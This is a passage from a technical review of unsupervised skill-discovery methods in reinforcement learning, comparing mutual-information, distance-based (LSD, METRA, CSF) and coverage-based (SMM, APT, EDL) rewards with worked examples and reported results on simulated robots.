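Counting is impractical in Atari games, where the agent sees screen images and rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so the researchers compared DISDAIN with random network distillation (RND) instead. RND rewards the agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. Agents had 64 codes and 20 steps per skill, and the researchers ran each method three times per game. DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills in 52 of 57 games, by more than five in 18 of them and by more than ten in six. RND increased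 it in only 28 games, about as many as expected by chance, and the ensemble without the bonus increased it in 35. Giving RND more weight made skill learning worse. The paper attributes RND's poor results to its design for task rewards that stay fixed, whereas a discriminator's reward changes throughout training.

Learning more skills did not always increase coverage. In six games, the researchers counted the distinct positions the player's character reached in an episode. DISDAIN raised this number in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but in the other four games all the methods did about equally well.

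The bonus fades as the discriminators' predictions converge, leaving the agent with only the original reward, which has a maximum of log N. This did no harm in Four Rooms, because the agent must use every square it can reach to make all 128 codes distinguishable. With only four codes, the skills could shrink back to neighbouring squares once the bonus had gone.

### Adding skills to raise the maximum

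If the maximum is too easy to reach, the designer can raise it by adding skills, but this makes learning harder. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that agents with a fixed number of skills were harder to train as that number grew, even with very large batches of data. They therefore started with few skills and added more whenever the discriminator gave the correct skill a probability of about 86%. Each time, the number of skills K grew to 1.5K + 1, rounded down, up to a limit set in advance. An agent starting with 8 skills and a limit of 64 would go to 13, 20, 31, 47 and then 64.

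This schedule adds skills as the reward nears its maximum. At 86% the reward is only 0.15 nats below log K, and multiplying K by 1.5 raises the maximum by about 0.41 nats. On HalfCheetah, agents mastered 64 skills much faster with the schedule than when they started with all 64. The schedule also helped DIAYN and VIC, and let a single agent learn up to hundreds of behaviours.

Achiam and colleagues also introduced VALOR, a method that removes one easy way of earning the reward. Its discriminator receives only the changes between 11 observations spread over the episode. Two skills that stand still in different poses both produce changes of zero, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart. The agent therefore has to move, but it need not move far.

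The results were weaker on harder problems. A simulated humanoid with 335 state dimensions learned no natural crawling or walking. In a maze for the Ant, a controller did better with pretrained VALOR skills than with a random network in their place, but no better than when it learned its low-level movements from scratch.

*One After Another* (Shafiullah and Pinto, 2022) presents DISk, a method that adds skills one at a time. Each new skill has its own network, and the earlier skills no longer change. The new skill earns more the further its states are from those that earlier skills visited, and less the further they are from its own recent states. DISk measures both distances to the third-nearest state. It has no discriminator that needs data before it can recognise a skill, so a state far from all the earlier skills earns a high diversity reward on the first visit. The penalty for leaving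 the skill's own recent states also rises at first, but it falls as more of those states come from the new region. The diversity reward grows with distance, so it has no ceiling at log N.

Shafiullah and Pinto report that DISk learned better skills than DIAYN and a variant of DADS on four simulated robots, and performed better on later tasks. The comparison with DIAYN cannot isolate the effect of adding skills gradually, because DISk also uses a different reward. DISk also measures distance between velocities instead of full states, which directly favours skills that move in different ways. Shafiullah and Pinto found this choice crucial to success, although the comparison was fair because the other methods received the same velocity information.

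Having too many skills can also be a problem, because an agent with as many skills as squares can memorise one square for each skill. Laskin and colleagues, who raise this problem, add that it has not yet arisen in practice, because existing methods support few skills compared with the number of possible observations.

A list with one skill per state counts as a success in Four Rooms, where agents with more skills reached more of the squares that the researchers set as goals. It's less helpful to a controller that has to combine skills. Campos and colleagues point out that such a controller must search through as many options as there are states, which makes exploration inefficient in a large environment. The right number of skills therefore depends on whether the designer wants to reach particular states or make later learning easier.

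Laskin and colleagues' method, CIC, performed best when the skill code was a list of 64 numbers, and did no better than earlier methods when the list had fewer than ten. The reward in the version they chose depends only on how varied the agent's movements are, so these results don't show that raising the maximum of a distinguishability reward works. The discriminator helps define which movements count as similar, but the agent gets no reward when it recognises the skill. When they added a discriminator term to the reward, the average score on later tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.62, where 1 is expert performance.

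### How many distinct skills exist

Adding codes eventually stops helping. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that in an environment with |S| states, maximising mutual information generally produces at most |S| distinct skills. Mutual information is the skills' average divergence from their mixture, so at the maximum every skill in use must have the same divergence d. Otherwise, using the more distant skills more often would increase mutual information.

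The limit of |S| skills follows from counting equations and unknowns. The mixture is a list of |S| probabilities that sum to one, so it has |S| − 1 free values, and d brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill in use adds an equation, since its divergence from the mixture must equal d. More than |S| skills would give more equations than unknowns, and such a system has a solution only in special cases. There can also be fewer than |S| skills, as in one of the paper's examples, which has three states but only two skills.

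Far more policies than skills could be optimal for some task, up to |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, that is up to about 10⁶⁰ policies, compared with at most 100 skills. An agent that only picks its best skill for a new task will therefore often do worse than the best policy.

The paper's positive result, that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for an unknown task, measures the cost of adapting as

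regret + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)

where ρ is the starting state distribution and ρ* is the distribution after adaptation. The regret is how much less reward ρ* earns than the best policy would. At the best starting point, the highest cost that any reward function can cause equals the maximum mutual information.

This guarantee requires the maximum over any number of skills, which can be much higher than log N, the maximum for the designer's N codes. In the 10 by 10 grid, four skills on neighbouring squares reach log 4, but their average distribution gives the other 96 squares zero probability, so the divergence is infinite for any ρ* that visits one of them. A task that rewards only one of those 96 squares can therefore make the cost arbitrarily high.

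At the overall maximum, no achievable distribution has a divergence of more than log |S| from the average, so the skills must together visit every state that some policy can reach. In the 10 by 10 grid, ignoring the time it takes to walk to each square, the maximum is log 100, or 4.605 nats, and the agent attains it with 100 skills that each occupy a different square. Laskin and colleagues warn about this kind of one-to-one list of skills and states. The result also supports their view that poor coverage comes from having too few skills, at least in environments small enough for an agent to have as many skills as states. A robot with continuous joint angles has far too many states for that.

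The guarantee also assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly in a single step, a model of adaptation that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". A real learner adjusts a network's parameters and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits.

### Telling the two causes apart

The average reward, excluding any exploration bonus, indicates which problem an agent has. If it is close to log N, the skills are already distinguishable and the proxy has saturated. A temporary bonus may move the skills, but the original reward won't keep them spread out, so the designer needs more codes or a different reward. If the average reward has leveled off well below log N, the agent could still earn more, and a discriminator that lacks data may be holding it back.

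The agents without a bonus in Four Rooms were in the second situation. Their 30 effective skills correspond to 3.40 nats, below the maximum of 4.63 for 103 reachable squares. Better exploration brought the best runs to about 4.50. With fewer codes, the same agents could have saturated the reward. Each room has roughly 25 squares, so an agent with 20 codes could give every skill its own square without leaving the first room. Its reward would then be log 20, the maximum for 20 codes, with most of the grid unexplored.

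A reward below log N can also have other causes. Training may not have finished, the skills may act too randomly, or the environment may have fewer than N distinguishable states, as in Four Rooms with 128 codes. To check whether a lack of data is the cause, a researcher can keep the skills fixed, send them repeatedly into states the agent rarely visits, and train a new discriminator on the results. If the new discriminator recognises the skills there and the old one did not, the old one was penalising exploration. If the new one also fails, the skills overlap and the policy has to change.

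## Rewarding how far apart behaviours are

If skills have saturated a distinguishability reward, the designer can switch to a reward that grows with the distance between the skills, usually measured by the Wasserstein distance. If we picture each skill's visits as a heap of sand spread over the states, the Wasserstein distance between two skills is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other.

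In the two-interval example, sliding the whole heap by d takes the least work, so the Wasserstein distance is d, however large d becomes. It does not depend on the width w of the intervals, so an agent no longer gains by standing still. Stretching every position by a factor c multiplies the Wasserstein distance by c but leaves mutual information unchanged, so the designer has to decide how to measure distance.

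### The LSD reward

LSD, the method that Park and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from VIC, the earlier mutual information method, which looks only at the first and last states of an episode. A learned function φ turns each state into a list of numbers as long as the code z. Let Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) be the change in this list over an episode of T steps. If the discriminator uses Δ as its guess of the code, its reward is −½‖z − Δ‖², apart from a constant. Multiplying this out gives

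Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The agent cannot affect the last term. The first term grows as Δ gets longer in the direction of z, and the second penalises the length of Δ. The reward is highest when Δ equals the code, and any further change lowers it. For example, with a one-dimensional code of z = 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5 at Δ = 1 and to zero at Δ = 2.

LSD keeps only the first term, Δ·z, which has no such peak. On its own this would be easy to exploit, because doubling every output of φ would double the reward without any movement. Park and colleagues therefore require that, for any two states x and y,

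‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

A function that obeys this limit is called 1-Lipschitz. The reward can then be at most ‖z‖ × ‖s_T − s₀‖. With a code of length 1, an agent can earn a reward of 10 only if it ends the episode at least 10 units from where it started.

The limit also prevents φ from magnifying a tiny movement, which DIAYN's discriminator could do. If a radian and a metre each count as one unit, bending a joint by 0.01z radians earns at most 0.01 on average, while walking 10z metres can earn 10.

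The total change Δ is the sum of the changes at each step, so the agent can receive the reward in instalments:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

where s′ is the state that follows s. Movements that reverse themselves cancel out. Park and colleagues found that on the Ant, the learned φ had almost no correlation with the angles of the leg joints, which swing back and forth as the robot walks. It followed the robot's position on the floor instead.

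Training alternates between updating φ and updating the policy, both to maximise the same reward. LSD enforces the limit with spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer of the network so that it cannot stretch its input. In tests on the Ant, coverage fell drastically when Park and colleagues dropped the limit, replaced the inner product with a squared distance, or used φ of a single state instead of the change in φ between states. Adding spectral normalisation to DIAYN did not help, because DIAYN's reward does not favour larger values of φ.

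### How all skills can become one skill

Rewarding distance does not automatically produce different skills. Park and colleagues show this with one-hot codes, the usual way to label N separate skills, in which skill k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. These codes do not average to zero. With four skills, the average is 1/4 in every position.

Suppose the agent finds a state 20 units from the start and goes there whatever code it is given. The function φ can record this distance in its first position and leave the others at zero. The skill whose code has a 1 in that position earns 20 and the other three earn nothing, so the average reward is 5. Four skills that each travelled 20 units in a different direction could earn more, but the agent can also keep raising the average by going further in the same direction, without ever learning a second one.

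LSD avoids this by centring the codes. Each skill's code has a 1 in its own position and −1/(N − 1) in every other, which is −1/3 for four skills. The codes average to zero, so if every skill ends in the same state, the rewards also average to zero. An agent can earn a positive average reward only if its destination depends on the code.

Continuous codes from a standard normal distribution already have a mean of zero, but they produced less variety than the centred discrete codes. They led mainly to skills that moved the Ant as far as possible, while the 16 centred discrete codes produced five ways of walking, six of turning, three poses and two flips.

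### LSD on the Ant and the Humanoid

Park and colleagues compared LSD with six earlier methods, including DIAYN and DADS, on the Ant and on the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. Every method learned continuous skills, usually with two-dimensional codes. They measured coverage by running 200 randomly chosen skills and counting how many 1-by-1 squares of the floor the robot entered.

LSD covered more squares than every other method on both robots. On the Ant, its skills moved the robot far in almost every direction. The only other method that travelled without being set up to focus on the robot's position was IBOL, which first trains a low-level policy to make distant states easier to reach. LSD also went further than versions of DIAYN and DADS whose discriminator or model used only position. A controller that combined LSD's skills earned the most reward on four tasks in which the two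 robots had to reach one or several goals.

Longer skill training also helped LSD on the hurdle course, where it had hurt DIAYN and DADS. A controller using LSD skills improved as skill training increased from 500,000 to two million episodes.

A simpler experiment gives exact figures for another advantage of LSD. Since the reward depends on changes in φ, a code works as a direction. To reach a goal g from a state s, the agent can choose the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g), and choose again after each step, without further training. Park and colleagues tested this on a point that moves up to one unit along each axis per step. It trained in episodes of ten steps and then had 100 steps to reach a random goal. The table gives the share of goals reached:

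| Largest goal coordinate | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN with position hidden from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 40 | 100% | 12% | 35% |
| 80 | 92% | 5% | 15% |

DIAYN's codes represent places rather than directions. When a goal lies outside the training area, the discriminator gives a code far from any used to train the policy. The agent in this experiment is a point that can move freely, so the experiment tests how well it can reuse its skills, not whether it can learn to walk.

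### Measuring distance in steps

LSD's measure of distance works poorly on camera images. Suppose a fixed camera films a robot against a plain background and the designer compares images pixel by pixel. The difference from the first image grows as the robot moves away from its first position, but only until the two outlines no longer overlap. After that, the difference is the same whether the robot is one metre away or ten. The distance has a ceiling for the same reason that mutual information did in the two-interval example.

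*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces this distance with the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. Temporal distance depends on how the environment works, not on how the observations represent it.

The reward comes from the Wasserstein dependency measure, the Wasserstein distance between two sets of state-code pairs. In the first set, each state is paired with the code that produced it. In the second, the codes are shuffled at random. Mutual information compares the same two sets using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ignores how far apart the states are. In the two-interval example, shuffling gives half the states the wrong code. If only the states may move, that half must move by d, so the measure is d/2, which grows without limit as d increases.

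Computing this directly would be hard, so METRA uses an equivalent form. A score function f(s, z) gives high scores to matched pairs and low scores to shuffled ones, and the measure is the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz f can achieve. METRA takes f(s, z) = φ(s)·z and considers only the last state of each episode. With z̄ as the average code, the result is a sum over steps of

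(φ(s′) − φ(s))·(z − z̄)

If the codes average to zero, this formula is LSD's reward. LSD therefore maximises the same simplified measure with a different distance. LSD first centred its codes as a practical fix, but the centring also follows from the z̄ in the formula.

With temporal distance, the limit on φ has to hold only between consecutive states, where it is ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1. A route of k steps can then change φ by at most k. METRA repeats the following procedure:

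1. Draw codes at random, run an episode with each, and store the transitions.
2. Update φ to increase (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, minus a penalty for steps that change φ by more than 1.
3. Raise the weight of this penalty, λ, if φ breaks the limit too much, and lower it otherwise.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, using (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z as the reward.

This reward has a maximum. With a code of length 1, an agent can earn at most 1 per step, or 200 in an episode of 200 steps. But to earn 200, it must end in a state that no policy could have reached in fewer than 200 steps. If it spends the episode moving to a state that is only 20 steps away, it earns at most 20. Modest behaviour cannot attain the maximum, so the second condition for saturation fails.

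The code has only a few dimensions, so φ cannot encode everything about the state. The objective is highest when φ encodes the features that take longest to change. A robot can switch between leg poses in a few steps but needs many steps to cross the floor, so φ comes to represent position. METRA aims to approximately cover a few directions that take many steps to traverse, instead of trying to visit every possible state.

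### METRA's results

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the agent received positions, angles and speeds. In the other three, Quadruped (a four-legged robot), Humanoid and a kitchen with a robot arm, it received only 64-by-64-pixel colour images. They usually ran each method eight times and measured how much floor the skills covered, or how many of six kitchen tasks the skills happened to complete.

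METRA had the best coverage in most environments and was the only method that learned to move the Quadruped or the Humanoid around from images. LSD learned to walk when it received positions and angles but failed with images, as expected from the argument about pixels. CIC also covered little ground. A controller that used METRA's skills scored best or nearly best on five later tasks. METRA also did best on five goal-reaching tasks that allowed no further training, outperforming even LEXA, a method designed for reaching goals.

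In the image experiments, the designers coloured the floor to help the agent tell from an image where it was. On a plain floor, with a camera that follows the robot, two distant places could look identical, and φ would have to treat them as the same state. Temporal distance does not depend on how the observations represent a state, but the observations must still contain enough information to identify the state.

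METRA's latent distance is also symmetric, while temporal distance may not be. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 steps to climb back. The change in φ cannot exceed 1, the smaller number, in either direction, so the climb earns almost nothing. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using an asymmetric distance instead. They add that most movements in their test environments take about as long one way as the other.

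### Is it still mutual information?

Replying to METRA in *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. "MISL" stands for mutual information skill learning. Benjamin Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a co-author.

Zheng and colleagues first examine how METRA trains φ. The theory sets a separate limit for every pair of consecutive states, but the algorithm has only one penalty weight, λ. They conclude that in practice the algorithm limits the average of ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖², which should settle at 1. After 20 million steps on the Ant, they measured an average of 0.9884. The values varied between pairs, which they take as evidence that φ does not respect the limit for every pair.

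Zheng and colleagues' proof ignores the cap that METRA's algorithm puts on the credit φ can get for a step below the limit. They leave the cap out because it is small, at 0.001, but a smaller cap matters more, since it prevents short steps from making up for long ones. The measurements on the Ant are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

They then compare this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matched pairs from shuffled ones. One contrastive objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between a code and a transition, meaning a pair of consecutive states:

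average of [(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z] − average of [log of the average over z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′)]

where z′ is a randomly drawn code. The first term is METRA's reward. The second penalises large changes in φ. If codes have length 1 and k dimensions, a small change v costs about ‖v‖²/(2k), so the penalty is nearly proportional to the squared length that METRA limits. For k = 2 and ‖v‖ = 1, the approximation gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.236. Training φ in METRA is therefore close to maximising a bound on mutual information.

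The policy is different. Earlier methods trained the policy and the discriminator on the same bound, but METRA's policy receives only the first term. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration". The following figures, for two-dimensional codes of length 1 and a fixed φ, show what it does to an agent that moves exactly in the direction of its code:

| Change in φ | Reward without the term | Reward with the term |
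|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |

With the term, moving further still increases the reward, but by less and less. The term does more harm early in training, when the agent has not yet learned which direction each code corresponds to. A change of length 1 in a random direction gets an average reward of zero without the term and −0.24 with it, so with the term the agent would do better to stand still.

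Zheng and colleagues also show that, under some approximations, METRA's policy maximises a lower bound on an information bottleneck. The bottleneck is the information that a transition gives about the code, minus the information that the change in φ retains about the transition. They interpret METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration term, which comes from removing the penalty.

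### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ directly on the contrastive objective, so it does not need λ, and it gives the policy the same reward as METRA. CSF estimates successor features, which are the total future change in each dimension of φ, rather than the expected return as a single number. Multiplying these estimates by a code gives the expected return for that code.

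The tests of the ingredients used the Ant, with ten runs for each version. METRA performed as well with the contrastive objective for φ as with its own. CSF failed to discover skills when the anti-exploration term was restored to its policy reward. It also failed when the inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z was replaced with other ways of scoring a match, such as a score based on squared distance. This last result agrees with LSD's own tests, in which the inner product was also essential.

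The main comparison covered METRA's five environments and Robobin, in which a robot arm reaches for objects and pushes them. CSF and METRA came out about even:

| Measure | CSF better | METRA better | About equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, six environments | Robobin | Quadruped | the other four |
| Time spent at a goal, without further training, six environments | Ant | Quadruped, Humanoid and kitchen, by a small margin | HalfCheetah and Robobin |
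| Reward with a trained controller, five tasks | Ant with several goals | Quadruped with one goal | the other three |

The methods sometimes used different kinds of code. On the Humanoid, for example, CSF's code had eight dimensions and METRA's had two, and in the kitchen CSF's code had four dimensions while METRA used 24 separate codes. The comparison shows that CSF is competitive, but it does not isolate the effect of the new objective.

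Both groups agree that a policy trained only to maximise mutual information explores poorly, and CSF's failure when the anti-exploration term is included confirms this. They disagree about why the remedy works. Park and colleagues credit the Wasserstein measure and its temporal distance, while Zheng and colleagues credit a contrastive φ, a policy reward without the anti-exploration term, and the inner product.

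The experiments do not settle this, because CSF still involves distance. Its contrastive objective also discourages φ from changing much in one step, so two states with very different values of φ will usually be many steps apart. LSD's coverage collapsed when Park and colleagues removed the limit on φ, which suggests that some restriction like this is necessary, but METRA's success with the contrastive objective suggests that it need not come from a Wasserstein distance. CSF's policy reward is also no longer a lower bound on mutual information, since dropping the penalty can raise the reward above the true value. Whether to call such a method mutual information learning is partly a matter of definition.

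### Where the distance runs out

In a bounded space, a distance reward also has a maximum. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor 40 metres long and moves up to one metre per step. One skill can reach the left wall in 20 steps and another the right wall, and each has then earned its maximum reward. The remaining 180 steps of a 200-step episode add nothing to the total. Apart from discounting, the total depends only on the first and last states, so a skill that reaches the wall, explores a side room and returns earns no more than one that stays at the wall.

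This reward also saturates, but only after the skills have crossed the corridor. That is enough if the designer wants the robot to be able to reach far places, but the reward saturates too early if the designer wants it to visit every room or handle the objects in them.

The measure of distance can also favour the wrong movements. LSD measures distance in the same standardised units that Park and colleagues used to compare first and last states. If one standard deviation is 0.5 metres for the robot's position and 0.5 radians for a joint, a walk of 50 metres counts as 100 units, while bending the joint by one radian counts as two. The joint has a limited range, so the robot walks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the reachable region in these units still influences which skills LSD learns.

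Waving a robot arm about would count as movement even if the arm never touched anything. In three simulated tasks where an arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, Park and colleagues therefore had LSD and the methods they compared it with consider only the object. LSD moved the object in the most varied directions and even learned to pick it up. But the researchers had chosen the object as what mattered, much as Eysenbach and colleagues had chosen position for DIAYN.

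### Far-reaching skills that are hard to use

Even when the measure suits the task, skills can go far without being useful. In LSD, a continuous code sets a skill's direction but not its distance, so every skill travels as far as it can. When Park and colleagues trained the Ant with codes of three, four or five dimensions, it still mostly learned to walk, and several skills went in the same direction because the floor it moves across has only two dimensions.

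METRA has a similar problem with duplicates. In *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that METRA often learns clusters of skills that differ only slightly in direction. Their method, GISD, uses the symmetry of the robot's surroundings. If the Ant can walk north, it should be able to walk east by rotating the same movements 90 degrees. GISD builds this relationship into both φ and the policy, so rotating the skill code rotates the behaviour. They prove that in a symmetric environment at least one of the best solutions under the Wasserstein measure has this property, so searching only such solutions does not lower the maximum.

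The Ant experiment sampled 48 skills and measured how much of a 60 by 60 area the Ant visited. A similar experiment used Quadruped with camera images. GISD covered more than METRA in both and learned later goal-reaching tasks faster. However, each method was run only three to five times, and the conditions were changed to preserve the symmetry, for instance by recolouring Quadruped's floor. GISD also requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance. METRA's reward already allowed the symmetric solution, so GISD improved the results by making that solution easier to find, not by raising the reward's maximum.

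*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, also from 2026, calls wide coverage "necessary but insufficient" and identifies two further weaknesses in METRA. The first is that the same code no longer produced the same path when the robot started somewhere new. In training, the robot had always started at the same point and had access to its own coordinates. A controller that combines skills needs each one to work wherever the previous one ended.

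The second weakness is that a code's meaning changes during training. METRA stores old episodes with the codes that produced them and trains on them repeatedly. A code that once sent the robot north may later send it east, but the stored episodes still link it to north. Training more often on the same data makes this worse. METRA made only one update for every 16 steps on Quadruped and Humanoid, and Park and colleagues listed this low update rate as a cause of its inefficient use of data.

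The paper's method, GenDa, gives each stored episode a new code, the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T) under the current φ. These codes need not average to zero. If every episode moved φ in the same direction, each would match its code perfectly, and the skills could collapse into one, as they could with LSD's one-hot codes. GenDa therefore adds a term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart. To make skills work from new starting points, it also trains the policy on a summary of the state that omits what φ already records, such as the robot's position.

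GenDa achieved the best coverage in every environment tested, with four runs per method. It also learned useful movements for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, while METRA, CSF, DIAYN and CIC failed on both. A reward for distance therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn to move a complicated body, even when, as with these two robots, it receives numerical states instead of images.

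## Rewarding coverage of the state space

A designer who wants a robot to look into the side rooms as well as reach the far wall can reward it for spreading its visits widely and evenly.

### Maximum-entropy exploration

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent can usefully learn when it has no task reward. One answer is to visit all states as evenly as possible. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less because of discounting. Maximum-entropy exploration means finding a policy that maximises the state entropy

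H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

In the 10 by 10 grid, four skills that each step to a different neighbouring square have a state entropy of log 4, or 1.386 nats. An agent that spends equal time in 50 squares has a state entropy of 3.912 nats, and one that spends equal time in all 100 has 4.605. This reward has a maximum, but an agent has to cover the whole grid to reach it, so the second condition for saturation fails.

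Near its maximum, state entropy falls only slightly when an agent misses a few states. An agent that covers 90 of 100 squares evenly and ignores a closet of ten has 4.500 nats, only 0.105 below the maximum. Hazan and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which they used in their experiments. It is the divergence D(U‖d), where U is the uniform distribution over states and d is the distribution of states the agent visits. This divergence is infinite if the agent never visits some state.

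An agent cannot treat state entropy as an ordinary reward, because a square becomes less valuable the more often the agent visits it. If the agent always heads for the rarest square, that square soon becomes the most common one. The algorithm in the paper therefore builds up a collection of policies:

1. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which the objective would rise if the collection visited it more. Rarely visited states get the highest reward.
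3. Train a new policy on this reward, which stays fixed during the training.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight.

At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it to the end. The collection's visits are the weighted average of its members' visits, so adding a policy that goes to rare states makes that average more even. Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection comes within any chosen ε of the highest achievable entropy, as long as the agent can estimate its visits accurately and find a nearly optimal policy for each reward.

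In an unknown environment, the number of episodes needed for the guarantee includes a term that grows as |S|³/ε⁶, where |S| is the number of states and ε is the margin. For 100 states and a margin of 0.1 nats, that term is 10¹² episodes before any constants. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent may need far fewer, but a robot has vastly more than 100 states.

### Matching a target distribution

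A designer may not want all states visited equally. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let the designer choose a target distribution p*(s) and train the agent to match it. The reward in their method, SMM, is

log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

where ρ(s) is the share of time the agent currently spends in s. With an even target over 100 squares, a square where the agent spends 4% of its time earns −1.386, and a square where it spends 0.25% earns +1.386. When the agent matches the target exactly, every square earns zero. The reward is then flat, as it is under saturation, but by that point the agent is doing what the designer asked for.

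When the target distribution is uniform, SMM maximises state entropy. Lee and colleagues describe the training as a game between a policy, which is rewarded for reaching states that a density model rates as rare, and the density model, which is trained on the states the policy visits. If each is trained only against the other's latest version, the agent can oscillate. In a small gridworld, it alternated between the left and right halves. Training each against the average of the other's past versions stopped the oscillation. As in the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, the average of many policies explores well, but the last policy alone may not.

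Lee and colleagues tested SMM on a simulated robot arm with a block on a table and on D'Claw, a real three-fingered hand that turns a handle. After a million steps in the arm environment, SMM's state entropy was at least as high as that of the other exploration methods. They concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because SMM maximises state entropy. In a more independent test, they hid a goal and counted the episodes each method needed to find it. SMM's success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's, and SMM reached that method's success rate in a quarter of the episodes. On D'Claw, SMM policies trained in simulation turned the real handle further in both directions than the alternatives did. Each result comes from four or five training runs.

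SMM also has a version with several skills, where skill z receives

log p*(s) − log ρ(s|z) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

Its last two terms are the DIAYN reward. Lee and colleagues remark that mutual information methods leave out the second term, which rewards a skill for reaching states it has rarely visited, and suggest that this omission may be why those methods failed on complex tasks.

However, by Bayes' rule, the last three terms add up to −log ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the average over all skills, so the total depends only on the skills' combined coverage. Two skills that divide a grid between them score the same as two identical skills that each cover all of it. Mutual information distinguishes these two cases but leaves ties between narrow and wide coverage. The objective may still help the agent learn, since each skill has less to cover if the skills do divide the state space. In the hidden-goal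 test, using more skills helped, although by less when the agent also averaged over past policies.

### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

An agent in a grid can count its visits to each square, but a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. It can instead measure how crowded a state's surroundings are. Suppose the agent has stored n states, each described by D numbers, and the kth nearest neighbour of some state lies at distance r. Then about k of the n states lie in a ball of radius r, whose volume is proportional to rᴰ. The density there is roughly proportional to k/(n rᴰ), and its negative logarithm is

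D log r + a constant

The average of this quantity over all stored states estimates their entropy. The constant doesn't matter when the agent's only objective is to raise the entropy.

For example, 101 positions spaced evenly along one metre are each 1 cm from their nearest neighbour. If the agent spreads the same number of positions along ten metres, that distance becomes 10 cm, and the entropy estimate rises by log 10, or 2.303 nats. Stretching the positions this way leaves mutual information unchanged but raises a reward based on state entropy alone.

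Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *APS*, turn the estimate into a reward for each step. It comes from their earlier method, APT, and equals

log(1 + the average of rᴰ over the k nearest neighbours)

Adding 1 keeps the reward from falling below zero when the neighbours are very close, and averaging over several neighbours makes training more stable. In one dimension, the agent receives a reward of 0.095 when its neighbours are 0.1 units away, 0.693 when they are one unit away and 2.398 when they are ten units away. As the agent fills a region with visits, the distances shrink and the reward there falls, so it has to move elsewhere to keep getting high rewards.

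The distances depend on how the designer describes a state, as they do for LSD. APT first trains a network to summarise each observation in a shorter list of numbers, then measures distances between these summaries rather than between raw observations. A feature that the network discards adds nothing to the reward, however much the agent varies it.

### Exploring first and learning skills afterwards

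Mutual information methods penalize new states because they use the same policy to find states and to learn skills. Campos and colleagues remove this penalty by separating the two jobs in a three-stage method called Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL).

The first stage produces a set of states that cover the environment evenly. The agent can collect them using SMM, or the designer can supply them from a simulator that knows which positions are valid. Campos and colleagues call such a source an oracle. The set stays fixed after this stage.

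In the second stage, a neural network compresses each collected state into one of N codes and learns to reconstruct the state from the code alone. To do this well, it has to give nearby states the same code, so it divides the environment into N regions. For each code, it also learns a bell-shaped distribution q(s|z) centred in the code's region. In a corridor 12 units long, ten codes would ideally divide the corridor into stretches of 1.2 units each.

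In the third stage, the agent learns to go to the region that its code stands for. Its reward is log q(s|z). If the bell has a fixed width, this equals, apart from a constant,

−½ × (distance from s to the centre)² / width²

The reward rises all the way to the centre. Because the collected states do not change, H(S) is constant, so maximising H(S) − H(S|Z) only requires reducing H(S|Z), the uncertainty about the state within each skill. EDL therefore maximises the same mutual information as the methods it replaces, but a skill can no longer raise its score by moving to a place where it is easier to recognise, because the second stage has already assigned it a place.

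Campos and colleagues considered rewarding the agent with the probability of the correct code instead. That reward would be 1 everywhere in the right region and 0 outside it, so the agent would get no signal on the way there and no extra reward for going further in. They chose log q(s|z) partly because it avoids both problems.

### EDL in mazes

The experiments compared EDL with two mutual information methods, one for each way of writing the objective. They used two-dimensional mazes in which the agent sees its own position but not the walls. The agent can move up to 0.95 units along each axis per step, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Every method learned 10 skills, and the results are plots of the agent's paths in 20 runs of each, with no numerical measure of coverage.

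In a 5 by 5 maze, neither of the two earlier methods learned a skill that reached the right-hand side, while EDL's skills spread over the whole maze. EDL's skills were much the same when SMM replaced the oracle in the first stage, with slight differences because SMM collected more states near the walls. The version with SMM gives the fairest comparison in the paper, since EDL had to find the states by itself.

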